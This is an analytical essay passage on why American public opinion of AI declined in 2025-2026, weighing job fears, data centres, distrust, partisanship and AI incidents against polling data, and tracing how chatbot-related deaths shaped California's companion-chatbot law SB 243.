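Fear for jobs has the strongest evidence of any rival explanation. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup found a rise from 73% to 79% in a year, and Pew found one from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026. Opinion soured most among adults under 30, who were also among the groups whose job fears grew most. Gallup found an 11-point rise in the share of them who think AI does more harm than good and a 13-point rise in the share who expect job losses.

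Job fears don't explain the earlier improvement in opinion, though. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share who expected job losses fell by only two. People may also start to expect job losses because they have already turned against AI for some other reason. And most workers aren't worried about their own jobs. In March, 30% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

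Poll results also differ on how young people see AI's effect on jobs. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac's poll, at 81%, but CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were less likely than older people to foresee job losses.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run, are a more concrete grievance. They use a lot of electricity and water. In a Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 24% said they would support one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. By October, data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

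How much data centers seem to contribute to the general opinion of AI depends on how the pollster asks. RealClearPolling describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity bills as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. In Morning Consult's longer list of complaints about AI companies, wasting electricity and water came twelfth of sixteen, at 29%, behind misinformation at 39% and jobs at 38%. Voters in a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026) were more pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy than on jobs, and 63% thought it hurt privacy. Someone who objects to a data center because of noise and higher electricity bills may have no objection to chatbots.

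Distrust of technology companies is probably part of the reason opinion of AI is low. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Morning Consult found that people trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly slightly more than they trusted large technology companies in general (−14 against −18), and more than social media platforms (−23). AI may have inherited the bad reputation Facebook and others had already earned. Distrust could explain the decline in opinion only if it had grown, and the evidence for that is weak. In Gallup's latest survey, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, but it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

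Party politics fits the timing of recent changes in opinion quite well. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers. In 2025 the two parties were equally concerned about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By June 2026 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, 56% to 49%. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

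In between, an administration took office that promotes AI and opposes slowing it down. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become the party with less faith in the government's ability to regulate AI. That change reflects their view of who is in charge, and it could happen without any AI incident.

Politics seems to have shifted concern from one party to the other more than it has added to the total, since Pew's overall figure hardly changed while the parties swapped places. But Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop Gallup found in any political group. Some accounts exaggerate the gap between the parties. In one survey, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, yet the Washington Times (2026),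 describing that survey, wrote that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

Opinion of AI got worse or stayed flat as use rose, although direct experience should, if anything, have improved it. YouGov (2026) found in March that regular users expected good effects on society more often than bad ones (39% against 26%), while 62% of people who had only seen others use AI expected bad effects. If each group had kept its views as more people became regular users, average opinion would have improved. The gap between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like it are presumably more likely to use it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same as everybody else.

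The international pattern is similar. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in rich countries with many daily users tend to be more afraid of AI's future effects, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". People who use AI may learn both that it is useful and that it could do their job.

The best evidence that accumulated incidents explain the decline is what people complain about. Misinformation and fake content came first in Morning Consult's list, and 31% agreed that people were developing unhealthy relationships with AI products. Most people probably learned about such relationships from the news rather than from their own lives. The fall in trust in xAI and the growth in anger also fit this explanation.

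Neither Pew nor Gallup found the steady decline in opinion that a steady accumulation of damage from incidents should produce. Such damage should also make people trust AI's output less. But when Quinnipiac asked in March how often people can trust information that AI generates, 76% said hardly ever or only some of the time, largely unchanged from a year before. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points over the same period, apparently not because more people believed that AI makes mistakes. ChatGPT's arrival better explains the sudden drop in 2023, and jobs and politics better explain the decline in 2025 and 2026. Incidents may have contributed to both, but the polls can't show how much.

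### What incidents do when averages stay the same

An incident can affect people without changing how they answer polls. Suppose a mother has worried vaguely about chatbots for two years and tells Pew every summer that she is more concerned than excited about AI. In August she reads about Adam Raine. The following June she gives Pew the same answer, but she now connects her worry to a specific case, has told her sister about it, and has taken ChatGPT off her son's phone.

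People can hold alarming beliefs about AI without thinking about them much, so an incident may draw attention to worries they already have. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view but did not put AI in their top two, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which leaves only about 2% who did both. News of an incident may make AI much more important to voters in that quarter without changing their attitudes toward it.

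Public opinion of AI doesn't have to get worse before politicians act. In April 2025, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and by September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. With majorities that large, a few points more or less make little difference. Legislators usually lack a reason to deal with AI now instead of something else, a witness their colleagues will listen to, and a specific fault to correct, and an incident can supply all three.

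Supporters of California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, used incidents to argue for it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025 and cited Setzer's death in arguing for it, and Garcia testified in its favour. In August the Raine lawsuit and the report on Meta's rules gave supporters two more examples. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

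The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. These rules closely match what Garcia said had gone wrong, which is better evidence of the incident's influence on the law than the order of events alone. Meanwhile, average net trust in AI brands roughly doubled between the month Padilla introduced the bill and the month Newsom signed it.

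California was already passing many laws on AI, so it might have regulated these chatbots eventually without Garcia. Even after the deaths, campaigners did not get everything they wanted. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could lead to a complete ban on minors using companion chatbots.
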